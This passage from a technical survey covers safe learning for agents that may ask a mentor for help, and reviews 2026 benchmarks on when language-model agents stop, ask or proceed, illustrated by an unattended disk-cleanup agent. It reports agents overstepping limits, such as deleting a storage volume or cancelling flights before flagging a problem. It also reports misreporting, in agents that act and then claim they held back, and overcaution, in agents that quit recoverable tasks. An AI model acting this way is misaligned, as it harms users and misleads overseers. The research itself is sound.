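| Unaided decisions out of 1,000 | Chance of catastrophe at 0.1% risk each | Chance of catastrophe at 0.01% risk each |
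|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

An agent that asks for help nine times out of ten still has nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe at the higher risk. In most learning theory, the goal is only for the average loss per round to go to zero, which isn't enough here. If the risk in each of T rounds is 1/√T, the average goes to zero as T grows, but the risks add up to √T and catastrophe becomes almost certain. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero.

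An agent also needs some way to apply what it has learned to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that if the agent copies what the mentor did on a similar input, its payoff falls short of the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

Even with this assumption, the paper's first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help in the next. There are far more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them.

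Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent guesses in about 90% of the rounds, and about half of its guesses are wrong. A wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe on average, and never more than a 1 in 20,000 chance. Those risks add up to about 11, so the agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### When asking does work

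The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that the agent knows in advance and that an ordinary learner could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. This means the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with inputs that don't concentrate too heavily on a few points. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of behaviour a class can produce. Plaut and colleagues prove that under these conditions, regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question both go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

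The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight. In occasional, randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that would have chosen differently. In each round it picks a policy according to the weights. If the mentor has never chosen that policy's recommended action on a nearby input, the agent asks the mentor before acting.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes. The check for nearby inputs limits how bad any one mistake can be, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor chose the same action in a similar case. The proof multiplies the two limits and shows that their product goes to zero. The extra questions remain rare because a limited range of inputs can contain only so many that are far apart, though the proof needs a more careful count than this.

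Regret measures how much worse the agent does than its mentor, so the guarantee is worth little if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application altogether if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

The 2024 paper requires only that the agent avoid catastrophe, and it leaves open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can under similar assumptions. In its model, the agent may enter states it can never leave, and nobody resets it. Regret is the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have collected from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap accumulates regret at every later step.

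Their proof shows that an algorithm with a guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any changes. Over T steps, its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its bound for avoiding catastrophe, so if that bound goes to zero, the average regret per step does too. Earlier guarantees of this kind, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

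But the agent becomes independent very slowly. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10 and a million steps, that is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constants. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how far each new state is from the ones the agent has asked about. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't ready for practical use.

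### If the mentor doesn't answer

For the pessimistic agent, most unanswered questions do no harm. If X exceeds Y by enough to trigger a question and nobody replies, the agent can follow its own cautious policy, and the argument about the twin world still holds. But without a reply the agent learns nothing from the mentor, so it can no longer count on eventually matching them.

The zero condition fails when no mentor is available. Suppose the disk agent has never deleted an old folder, never archived one and never let the morning job fail. With a high enough β, it keeps a twin world for each of these events, so all three actions have a worst-case value of 0. Under the rule, the agent should defer, but the owner is asleep. All policies now look equally bad, and Cohen and Hutter's definition breaks ties arbitrarily, so the agent might delete the folders. The proof no longer rules this out,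 because it relies on the mentor choosing whenever Y is zero.

Making the agent more pessimistic by raising β doesn't fix this. It strengthens the theorem, but it also adds world-models to the worst case, which can only lower Y, so the agent depends more on its mentor.

Both parts of the proof for the algorithms by Plaut and colleagues depend on the mentor's answers. If the random questions go unanswered, the weights stop improving and nothing limits the number of mistakes. The agent also has to handle unfamiliar inputs without help, in situations very unlike any the mentor has shown it, where a mistake can do much more harm.

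An agent can still have a limited guarantee on a night when every input is familiar. If it always copies what the mentor did on an input within distance d, each decision adds at most L × d to the mentor's own risk. To keep the added risk below 1% over 1,000 decisions, L × d must be below 1 in 100,000. The disk agent can't use this guarantee because its old folders are unfamiliar.

### A tested program as mentor

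Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be a known-safe policy instead of a human. A program running such a policy can answer immediately at any hour, so the zero condition always leads to an action, even at night, when this step would otherwise fail. The theorems apply unchanged, because their only assumption about the mentor is that the agent's list of mentor-models includes its policy.

But a guarantee of matching the mentor is only as good as the mentor. If the program always leaves the disk alone, the agent is guaranteed only to eventually do at least as well as an agent that leaves the disk alone. The program also has no information about what the owner wants, so the agent can't learn by deferring to it whether the folders are clutter or the only copy of something.

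Safety also depends on the program. The theorem allows the mentor to cause an unprecedented event, and the agent is certain to hand over control when every option might lead to one. Designers may have tested the program only on ordinary nights, but it may take over after the agent has made changes the program would never have made, such as moving half of the folders. Designers therefore have to test it from states the agent might leave behind as well as from the start of a normal night.

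### Learning without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor. In each round, their agent either abstains, which scores 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work on one typical input, and its rewards on any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them.

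There are two proven limits on what an agent can guarantee. If inputs can be extreme enough, an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is far from the typical one, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. The agent can't safely find out whether committing would help, so it has to abstain every time.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the typical input and abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the rewards it has seen there show that committing is harmful. If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret goes to zero.

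The agent does make mistakes inside the trusted region. The region grows with the planned number of rounds, because any loss becomes tolerable over a long enough run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that this means no error in their model is permanent in an absolute sense. But the owner of the disk may not accept that a thousand successful clean-ups make up for losing the only copy of some results.

Two more of their assumptions fail in the disk example. One is that the agent sees the reward after it commits, but if it deletes the folders at 01:00, it can't learn what the owner thinks until morning. The other is that abstaining is safe, but here it makes the job fail.

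### Late answers

None of these theorems covers an answer that arrives late. Cohen and Hutter's mentor picks the action in the same step as the request. In the 2025 model with irreversible actions, the agent asks, sees the mentor's choice and acts within one step. One stage of Plaut and colleagues' proof uses a model in which the answer comes after the action, but that model assumes that no mistake is catastrophic.

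*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) studies delay in a different setting, where an expert watches a robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The paper reports that late interventions can significantly degrade what the robot learns. The expert may show the robot how to recover from a large error but not how to correct it early. The paper proposes a learning method that uses the timing and location of the interventions.

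If nothing changes while the agent waits, a late answer is as good as an immediate one, so the designer can leave the delay out of the model and the theorems apply. Otherwise, the agent needs a way to wait safely until the reply comes. Liaw and Plaut point out that an agent may have to act safely by itself for a while even when help will eventually arrive. But neither they nor Plaut and colleagues prove a guarantee for combining Liaw and Plaut's abstaining agent with a mentor who answers late. The disk agent would need such a guarantee, and it would also have to account for the 06:00 deadline.

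## Check what language-model agents do when the user is away

The agents in the theorems keep a list of possible goals and update the probability of each one, but a language-model agent has no such list. It gets an instruction in ordinary language, such as "free up disk space before the 06:00 job", and tools, which are programs it can call to list, move or delete files. It writes one tool call, reads the result and writes the next. It may mention two readings of the instruction, but its design doesn't make it compare them, and the program doesn't contain the figures 90%, 8% and 2%.

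A designer therefore can't make this agent cautious by replacing an average with a worst case. Its caution comes from its training, written rules, and settings that limit which tool calls the program will carry out. Researchers have begun to measure the resulting behavior. Four benchmarks from 2026 test how agents handle unclear or faulty instructions, but none tests an agent that asks a question, gets no answer and has to decide what to do before a deadline.

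### Written rules and permission settings

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its own. Both describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may not behave that way.

Anthropic acknowledges in its January 2026 constitution that an agent on a long task can lose a lot of time by waiting for a human. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as sending a question while continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It also wants Claude to be especially cautious before a destructive action, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then. OpenAI likewise tells its models, in the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, to keep irreversible losses small, for instance by making backups, and to tell people about side effects.

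For the disk agent, both documents support archiving the folders and leaving the owner a note. They are less useful if the archive is full. Pausing before deleting is then the cautious choice, but nobody will answer before 06:00, so the job will fail.

Permission settings work differently because a program enforces them, whatever the model writes. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let the user decide which commands need approval. Suppose deleting folders needs approval and the owner is asleep. If the program waits for an answer, the agent waits all night and scores −4. If the program refuses any command the owner hasn't approved in advance, the agent learns immediately that it can't delete the folders, and it can archive them if the owner has approved archiving. If the owner has turned approvals off, only the model's own judgement protects the folders.

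This kind of setting controls commands without checking how the agent interpreted the goal. It can block every deletion, but it can't distinguish clutter from the only copy of someone's results.

### How often agents decline to act

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents stop when they should. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks for 42 simulated environments containing things like email, files and bank accounts. In one task of each pair, the agent has what it needs and should act. The other task changes one detail, in an instruction, tool or piece of data, so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

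An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Choosing at random averages at most 25%. A program checks whether the agent made the tool call that mattered, and a language model, GPT-5.4, judges whether its final message amounts to a refusal or a question.

The table gives an example of each of the eight scenarios. The last column is the average score of the 17 models tested.

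| Reason to stop | Example | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Send the patient's record" to an address, without naming the patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | Book a flight out of Paris that leaves before the user can be there | 33% |
| High stakes | Post the user's salary details to the whole company | 36% |
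| Missing tool | Send a Slack message with only email tools available | 67% |
| Tool failure | A step the task can't do without always returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at 2 p.m. and the calendar says 3 p.m. | 28% |
| Risk found on the way | "Clean up my temp folder", where some files carry a "do not delete" label | 55% |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. Most failures came from acting when the agent should have stopped. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap in the other direction, at 91.7% for acting and 43.6% for stopping.

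The ambiguous-action tasks are the closest to the disk example, and the best score on them was 53.3%, by GLM-5. Agents did better when something visibly prevented them from continuing, such as a missing tool. When an instruction is ambiguous, the agent can pick one interpretation and every command will still work.

Liu and colleagues also found that models stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that change something, such as deleting a file, and 61.8% of tasks that only ask for a report. They conclude that models don't treat a change to the world as a reason for more restraint. The numbers are consistent with that, but the two groups contain different tasks, and not every change is irreversible. Still, the result shows that designers shouldn't expect models to take extra care merely because a command is destructive.

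When a model completed one version of a pair, it was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the other. The correlation was weak, averaging −0.10, but it was negative for 15 of the 17 models. Newer Claude and Gemini models had improved mainly by stopping more reliably, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at acting and worse at stopping.

Each model ran each task once, and its overall score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so small differences in rank mean little. GPT-5.4 was both a judge and one of the models tested, but Liu and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed closely with those of people and of judges from two other model families.

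A more basic limit for this report is that an agent passes only if it refuses or asks a question. The disk agent would probably fail if it archived the folders and explained why, although archiving is the sensible fallback when nobody can answer. The run also ends once the agent stops. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent notices that it shouldn't go ahead, but not what it would do for the rest of the night.

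### Noticing too late

An agent can fail to stop in several ways, and they matter differently to an absent owner. Liu and colleagues sorted the runs in which the agent should have stopped:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without refusing or asking | 17.8% |
| Acted, or gave an answer, as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

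Holding back silently does no direct harm, but the owner returns to a failed job with no explanation. Kimi K2.5 did this especially often, in 37.6% of its runs. The last row shows the least common outcome and the worst, because the owner also has a false report to deal with. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten runs where the task was to change something.

In one case, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In the scenarios where the problem became apparent partway through, 74% of failures happened after the agent had seen the warning in a tool's output.

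The order of steps therefore matters. An agent that checks for a replacement flight before cancelling the original can still back out, and so can a disk agent that copies the folders and verifies the copy before removing anything. Neither agent needs a better understanding of the user's wishes to take these precautions.

The same mistake happened outside a simulation at PocketOS, where a coding agent ran into a problem with login credentials and deleted a storage volume. Asking a question first would have delayed the work. If no one answered, the agent could safely have left the credential problem unsolved, since a login failure doesn't require deleting storage.

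### Acting on an assumption

An agent that goes ahead without the information it needs can at least say what it assumed. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AGENTHABIT* as one of 23 habits in which agents differ. They ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and recorded all 4,644 runs. Another language model then read each record and labelled the agent's first response to the first missing fact that could change the result.

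The benchmark uses five labels for these responses. The right-hand column applies them to the disk.

| Response to missing information | What the disk agent would do |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Message the owner and leave the folders alone |
| Proceeds and asks | Archive the folders and message the owner |
| Proceeds on flagged assumptions | Archive or delete the folders and record what it assumed |
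| Proceeds on unflagged assumptions | Delete the folders and report that it has removed the clutter |
| Omits the part that depends on the answer | Clear the temporary files and never mention the folders |

Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, though their smaller versions did so less. Qwen's and Google's models often made assumptions without asking or saying so. Song and colleagues give the example of a traveller who relies on public transport, books accommodation around a plan, and then discovers that the plan requires a car.

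Flagging an assumption helps an absent owner, but how much it helps depends on the action. A note saying "I assumed these folders were clutter" lets the owner recover the folders if the agent archived them but not if it deleted them, though both runs would get the same label.

The owner can't find out an agent's habits by asking it. When Song and colleagues asked 14 of the models how they typically behave, 91.4% of the answers described asking the user questions both before and after giving a first result. In the recorded tasks, the models did this 15.9% of the time. Similarly, 62.1% of the answers described proceeding on flagged assumptions, which the models did 35.5% of the time. Across all 23 habits, a model's most common answer matched its most common behaviour only about half the time, while choosing at random would have matched a third of the time.

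Telling the agent to behave differently may not help much either. The researchers instructed two Gemma models to adopt whichever behaviour they showed least often. This worked almost perfectly for the use of decorative symbols, where the larger model's rate of the requested behaviour rose from 16.5% to 98.4%. For handling missing information, the larger model's rate rose only from 1.6% to 11.6%, and the smaller model's stayed at 1.6%. Training the smaller model on recordings of Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its overall behaviour. These experiments cover one family of models and deliberately target its rarest behaviours, so an instruction to do something more natural might work better. The results are still a reason to test a written rule before relying on it.

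In these tasks, a simulated user was present and answered questions. Agents that proceeded on an assumption could usually have asked instead, so the results are weak evidence of how they would behave if they knew no one could answer.

### What changes when the agent can ask

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, measured the value of asking the user questions. They took tasks that at least two of three ordinary models could solve and introduced a fault into each instruction: an unclear intention, a false premise, a missing or wrong detail, or ambiguous wording. Seven models then attempted the original tasks, the faulty tasks with no way to ask, and the faulty tasks with a simulated user to question.

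Asking helped on operating-system and database tasks. GLM-4.7, for example, solved 88.3% of the original tasks, 43.8% when a detail was missing or wrong, and 62.0% when it could ask about such faults. Across the seven models, asking recovered about 20 percentage points when a detail was missing or wrong, but only about 8 when the user's premise was false. A user who starts from a false belief may not correct it when questioned. The averages are approximate because the paper reports two different sets of scores for GPT-5.2 without questions. For unclear intentions, it gives 50.0% in one place and 26.0% in another. Leaving GPT-5.2 out barely changes the 20-point gain.

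Asking questions lowered success on tasks that used outside services through an API, a fixed format for requests between programs. When the wording was ambiguous, success fell by about 25 points. Bao and colleagues identify two causes besides the extra text the agent had to keep track of. Some agents stopped formatting their requests correctly once they had begun a conversation. Others treated an ordinary technical error as an ambiguity that only the user could resolve, and gave up when they could have recovered by themselves.

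An unattended agent that gave up in this way could fail at jobs it was able to finish. Suppose the disk agent's first attempt to archive fails because the network drops for a second. If the agent sends the owner a question and waits, the job fails because it didn't retry. An agent needs to separate errors it can investigate from doubts about what the owner wants, and being able to ask seems to make that harder.

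Bao and colleagues also measured how often agents held off on using high-risk tools until they had asked for clarification. In tasks that involved such tools, agents did this nearly 60% of the time when the user's intentions were unclear, but only about 29% of the time for false premises and missing details. These figures may overstate how safe agents are when working alone, because the measure depends on when the agent asks. Under this definition, an agent that messages its sleeping owner at midnight and deletes the folders a minute later could count as safe. For unattended work, the measure would also have to record whether the owner answered.

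In these studies, the runs without questions come closest to a user being away. Agents did much worse on their own with a faulty instruction, but the runs don't show whether they chose good fallbacks. Bao and colleagues scored success against the original task, so an agent that recognised the fault and took a harmless, reversible step would get no credit.

### Users who can't supply the fact, and agents that quit

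Some users are present but unhelpful. Bao and colleagues simulated users with five styles of answering. With an "avoidant" user, who hesitated to give details, the models succeeded 56.6% of the time on average, compared with 67.3% for a "rational" user and 70.1% for a "spontaneous" one.

*The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by including a user who doesn't have the answer. Its system turns a manager's description of a problem into a mathematical model and solves it. A production planner might state the factory's normal capacity but forget the scheduled overtime. The system would then recommend paying an outside supplier for orders the factory could have handled, and no mathematical error would reveal the omission.

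Their method is closer to the reward hypotheses of the earlier sections than an ordinary language-model agent is. It considers the problem statements that the description could stand for. If they all imply the same correction, the system makes it. Otherwise it asks a targeted question, and if that doesn't settle the matter, it passes the case to a human. For example, if the description gives a budget of "approximately 80", the wording suggests that the figure may be wrong but not what it should be, so the system can correct it only if another part of the description gives the exact total.

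To test the questions, She and colleagues paired each description that lacked necessary information with six kinds of reply from a simulated user, whose information could be complete, partial, uncertain, wrong, contradictory or unavailable. This is a harder and more realistic test than one in which the user always knows the answer. It still doesn't reproduce an absent user, because the system finds out immediately that the fact is unavailable and its final step assumes that some other human can take over, whereas a disk agent at 02:00 gets no reply and has nobody to take over.

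In one of their experiments, GPT-5.1 solved problems much less accurately from one faulty description than from two or three faulty descriptions of the same problem, whose errors it could check against each other. This suggests that an agent working alone could compare its instructions with other sources. If its owner is asleep, it can't get a new description, but it may be able to read last month's instructions, a project's notes or the comments in the program that uses the folders.

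An agent that can't resolve an unclear goal can quit, and other researchers have started to study when agents do. Liu and colleagues describe concurrent work by Han Luo, Bingbing Wen and Lucy Lu Wang, who altered shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks so that some became impossible, then measured whether the agent stopped and how quickly. Liu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint outside the model that blocks a tool call if the instruction is incomplete, if the agent hasn't verified a fact, or if it lacks the authority to act. The agent then asks for clarification, makes a limited number of further checks, or hands the task over. Only the further checks help when no human is available, so the checkpoint also needs a default for the other two cases.

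### Testing an agent with silence

The differences between the studies come down to what the agent gets back when it asks.

| Study | Can the agent ask? | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Nothing, because the run ends |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | An answer from a simulated user |
| Bao and colleagues, asking allowed | Yes | An answer in one of five styles |
| Bao and colleagues, asking not allowed | No | – |
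| She and colleagues | Yes | A reply that may lack the necessary fact |

A designer can fill the gap with a fairly simple test. The agent works on a copy of the disk, with a message tool that confirms delivery but never returns a reply. A simulated clock moves forward with each step, so waiting uses up time. At 06:00 the designer records whether the job ran, where the folders are, whether anyone could restore them, and what the agent told its owner. As in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, each run needs a second version in which the agent is told plainly in its instructions that the folders are clutter. Without it, an agent that archives everything would look careful.

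The designer should also vary what goes wrong. The archive may be full, the first copy may fail, or the owner may reply at 05:55, too late to act on the answer. Each variation needs many runs, because Liu and colleagues found that the same model could pass a task once and fail it the next time. If an agent deletes the only copy in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 50 runs will include no such deletion. About 150 runs would bring that chance below 5%.

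## Measure what the caution costs and set its level

Before deciding how cautious an agent should be, a designer has to measure both the harm that caution prevents and the useful work it blocks. A test that counts only lost files would give a perfect score to an agent that never touches the disk, even though its jobs would fail every night.

### The cost of caution

The loss from caution is the reward an agent gives up compared with an agent that knows the true reward function. In the disk example, the informed agent averages a reward of 8.82, the same as an agent whose owner always replies in time.

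Some of this loss comes from not knowing which reading is right, rather than from caution. An agent that plans for the mean reward isn't cautious and deletes the folders, but it still averages 2.62 points less than the informed agent. The difference between a cautious agent's average and the mean-planning agent's is the loss from the cautious rule itself.

| Action | Average score | Loss against an agent that knows the reward | Loss against an agent that plans for the mean |
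|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 6.2 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Archive | 5.96 | 2.86 | 0.24 |
| Do nothing | −4 | 12.82 | 10.2 |

No planning rule can recover the 2.62 points on average. Only an answer, or some other evidence about the owner's wishes, could do that.

On average, doing nothing scores 10.2 points lower than deletion. It scores 14 points lower in the 90% case. It scores 16 points higher in the 8% case and 56 points higher in the 2% case, but these cases are too rare to make up the difference (−12.6 + 1.28 + 1.12 = −10.2).

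How likely would the severe case have to be for doing nothing to pay? Ignore the middle case, and let p be the probability that the folders are the only copy. Doing nothing breaks even with deletion when 56p = 14(1 − p), so p = 14 / 70 = 20%. That is ten times the agent's estimate. In general, a cautious action breaks even at

p = c / (c + s)

where c is what caution loses if the feared harm isn't real and s is what it saves if the harm is real. Archiving loses only 3 points to deletion if the folders are clutter and saves 67 if they are the only copy, so it breaks even at 3 / 70, or about 4.3%. At the agent's own estimate of 2%, doing nothing would break even only if losing the only copy scored about −690 instead of −60.

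### Evidence that strong caution does more harm than good

Cohen and Hutter report a 2003 finding by Gaskett, taken from a survey by García and Fernández, that planning for the worst result that could follow each action does more harm than good. Gaskett's agents were pessimistic about how the world would respond, so the finding applies to uncertain goals only by analogy. But worst-case planning over reward hypotheses has the same weakness, because it ignores how unlikely the worst case is.

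Gaskett also proposed a milder version. The agent assumes that at each later step, with some fixed probability, it will take the worst action instead of the best one. Suppose that after archiving the folders, the agent could either leave the archive alone (7) or empty it (−60). With a 5% chance of the worst action, archiving is worth 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × (−60) = 3.65. The agent plans as usual if this probability is 0 and is completely pessimistic if it is 1.

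Similar evidence comes from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up when the numbers in a problem are uncertain. Brown and colleagues cite this literature and call it well known that planning for the worst case gives overly conservative solutions in many domains. An agent can remove some of this excess caution without losing protection. Suppose the disk agent could also postpone the job until noon, which scores −4 in the "morning" row and 3 in the other two. Postponing has the same worst case as doing nothing, so a plain worst-case rule may pick either. Breaking ties by average score would lead the agent to postpone, which averages 2.44 instead of −4.

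Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that their lava robot would also avoid a pot of gold. That is another such loss, but their experiment couldn't measure it, because lava was the only new terrain on the test maps and avoiding novelty just made the route longer. In the video game Freeway, unfamiliar moves could be good, and the agent that Buckman and colleagues trained missed most of the available gain because it was cautious.

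### Evidence that caution can be cheap

Moderate caution can lower the average result very little, as it did in the factory-machine problem that Brown and colleagues used to test their blend of the average and CVaR. In the disk example, too, archiving instead of deleting lowers the average by only 0.24 points and raises the average over the worst 10% of cases from −28 to −3.4, a gain of about 100 points for each point given up.

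More caution than archiving isn't worth it. Doing nothing instead gives up another 9.96 points and raises the average over the worst 5% of cases by only 2 points, so about 5 points are lost for each point gained in those cases. Over the worst 10%, doing nothing is slightly worse than archiving.

Outside such small examples, caution can lower the average score a lot from the start. In the 2026 experiment on 100 random grids, CVaR lowered the average score by about 2 points for each point it gained in the worst cases with the accurate posterior, and by about 24 with the approximate one. These ratios are rough because neither worst-case gain was clear.

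Buckman and colleagues give a more general argument for caution. They expect most real tasks to have an enormous number of bad plans and only a few good ones, and an agent's data to contain little information about most of them. An agent that trusts its estimates will overrate some of the plans it knows little about, and since most plans are bad, the one it picks will probably be bad.

Their bound on the loss from planning with limited data shows how the strength of the caution enters. In simplified form,

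loss ≤ min over π of [(V* − V_π) + (1 + α) μ_π] + (1 − α) × max over π of μ_π

Here V* is the value of the best plan, V_π is the value of plan π, and μ_π limits the error in the agent's estimate for that plan. The strength α runs from 0 (no caution) to 1. Suppose the best plan is familiar, with μ = 2, and the least familiar plan has μ = 30. The bound is then 32 at α = 0, 18 at α = 0.5 and 4 at α = 1.

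Buckman and colleagues say that the best level of caution generally lies between the two extremes. Their bound doesn't show this. It is always lowest at α = 1, because no plan's μ can exceed the largest μ. A bound on the worst case favours maximum caution and leaves out the performance lost to caution when the estimates are right. That loss shows up only in experiments such as Freeway.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem is also evidence against the claim that pessimistic agents must perform badly, but only in the long run and only when they have a mentor who answers.

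Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different amounts of caution. Gaskett's finding is about extreme caution, while the encouraging results are about moderate caution. The remaining dispute is over how often unfamiliar options are good. The argument by Buckman and colleagues applies well to plans that an agent finds by searching through thousands of possibilities, and less well to a new tool that somebody built to be useful. The effect of caution also depends on whether a middle option exists. If the archive is full, the disk agent has to choose between deleting and doing nothing, and it loses 10.2 points by being cautious instead of 0.24.

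### Set the level from a stated tolerance

The owner can say in advance how often they would accept a bad result. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) connects this tolerance to a planning rule. Conformal prediction methods build sets of possible answers, calibrated to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The paper proves that these sets suit a decision maker who wants the highest value at risk, the score that a plan reaches or exceeds with a chosen probability. The matching rule is to choose the plan with the best worst-case score across the answers in the set.

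In the disk example, the agent can choose which readings to put in the set, as long as their combined probability is high enough.

| Accepted chance of a worse result | Readings in the set | Action | Worst score within the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Clutter (90%) | Delete | 10 |
| 8% | Clutter and only copy (92%) | Archive | 7 |
| 5% | Clutter and needed in the morning (98%) | Do nothing | −4 |

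At 8%, the best set contains the most likely and least likely readings but not the one in between. An agent that always added readings in order of probability, as the pessimistic agent does, would switch straight from deleting to doing nothing, without ever archiving.

Like value at risk, a tolerance stated this way limits how often a bad result may occur but not how bad it may be. At 10%, the agent deletes the folders however bad it would be to lose the only copy. The owner therefore needs to state both limits, and both are easier to judge in ordinary terms. If the agent finds old folders once a month, for example, a 2% risk means losing an only copy about once every four years.

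Stating a tolerance doesn't make the estimates behind it correct. Brown and colleagues point out that financial systems use risk measures and still occasionally crash, and that their own method doesn't guarantee safety.

### Set the level by stakes and reversibility

An agent can use different levels of caution for different actions, since a single level will be too strict for some and too loose for others. Brown and colleagues say that optimising for the worst cases makes sense in highly risk-sensitive fields such as driving and medicine, while the owner of a robot that vacuums office carpets may also care about efficiency. But they warn that ignoring average performance altogether can make an agent absurdly cautious even when the risks are high, like a car that never merges.

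The break-even formula shows how much reversibility matters. Suppose the owner has a backup, so that deleting an only copy scores −10 for the trouble of restoring it instead of −60. Doing nothing then saves only 6 points when the file is an only copy, and its break-even probability rises from 20% to 14 / 20, or 70%. For archiving, it rises from 4.3% to 3 / 20, or 15%. A designer could therefore let the agent delete files that have a tested backup and require a reply before it deletes anything else. This rule requires a reliable check that the backup works, but no estimate of what the owner wants.

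### Adjust the level from feedback

Designers often can't work out the right level in advance, but an agent that makes many similar decisions can adjust it from the results. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a simple rule for this. After each decision, the agent observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates its caution:

new caution = old caution + step size × (loss − target)

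With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 0.05, a loss of 1 raises caution by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A step with no loss lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so it takes 19 such steps to reverse the increase from one loss. This number depends only on the target, because the step size cancels out: 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

If the agent has exactly one loss in every 20 steps, its caution stays level, and its average loss equals the target of 5%. This is the core of the proof. Adding up the updates over t steps gives

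average loss = target + (final caution − initial caution) / (step size × t)

If caution has an upper limit, the last term shrinks as t grows, and the average loss ends up at or below the target. The proof makes no assumption about how the data arise, so it holds even if somebody chooses the situations to make the agent fail.

Caution stops rising only if enough of it makes the agent safe. Lekeufack and colleagues call this condition "eventually safe": once caution has stayed at or above some level for K steps, the average loss over those steps must be no higher than the target. The average loss after t steps is then at most

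target + [(safe level − initial caution) / step size + K] / t

If the safe level is 1 above the starting point and K is 1, the bound is 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the agent overreact to single losses.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot that had to cross an area busy with pedestrians taken from a video recording. The robot balanced its distance from the goal against its distance from people, and the rule adjusted the weight on people to keep the robot's average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more. They compared the rule with a planner that ignored people, one that always gave them a large weight, and one that calibrated sets of predicted positions and avoided every position in those sets.

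| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Hit a pedestrian? | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m |
| Avoids prediction sets (fastest version) | 24.7 s | Yes | 0.79 m |
| Feedback rule, step size 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m |
| Feedback rule, step size 100 | 17.4 s | No | 1.14 m |
| Feedback rule, step size 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 1.27 m |
| Always cautious | Never | No | 2.27 m |

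The always-cautious robot got stuck far from the crowd. The feedback rule avoided collisions only when its step size was large enough, since it adapted too slowly with smaller steps. Even then the robot came well within two metres of people, because the rule controls only the average. When the prediction sets grew so large that the robot had to stop, pedestrians sometimes walked into it. The test used one scene, one starting point and one goal, so it shows how the rule works more than how reliable it is.

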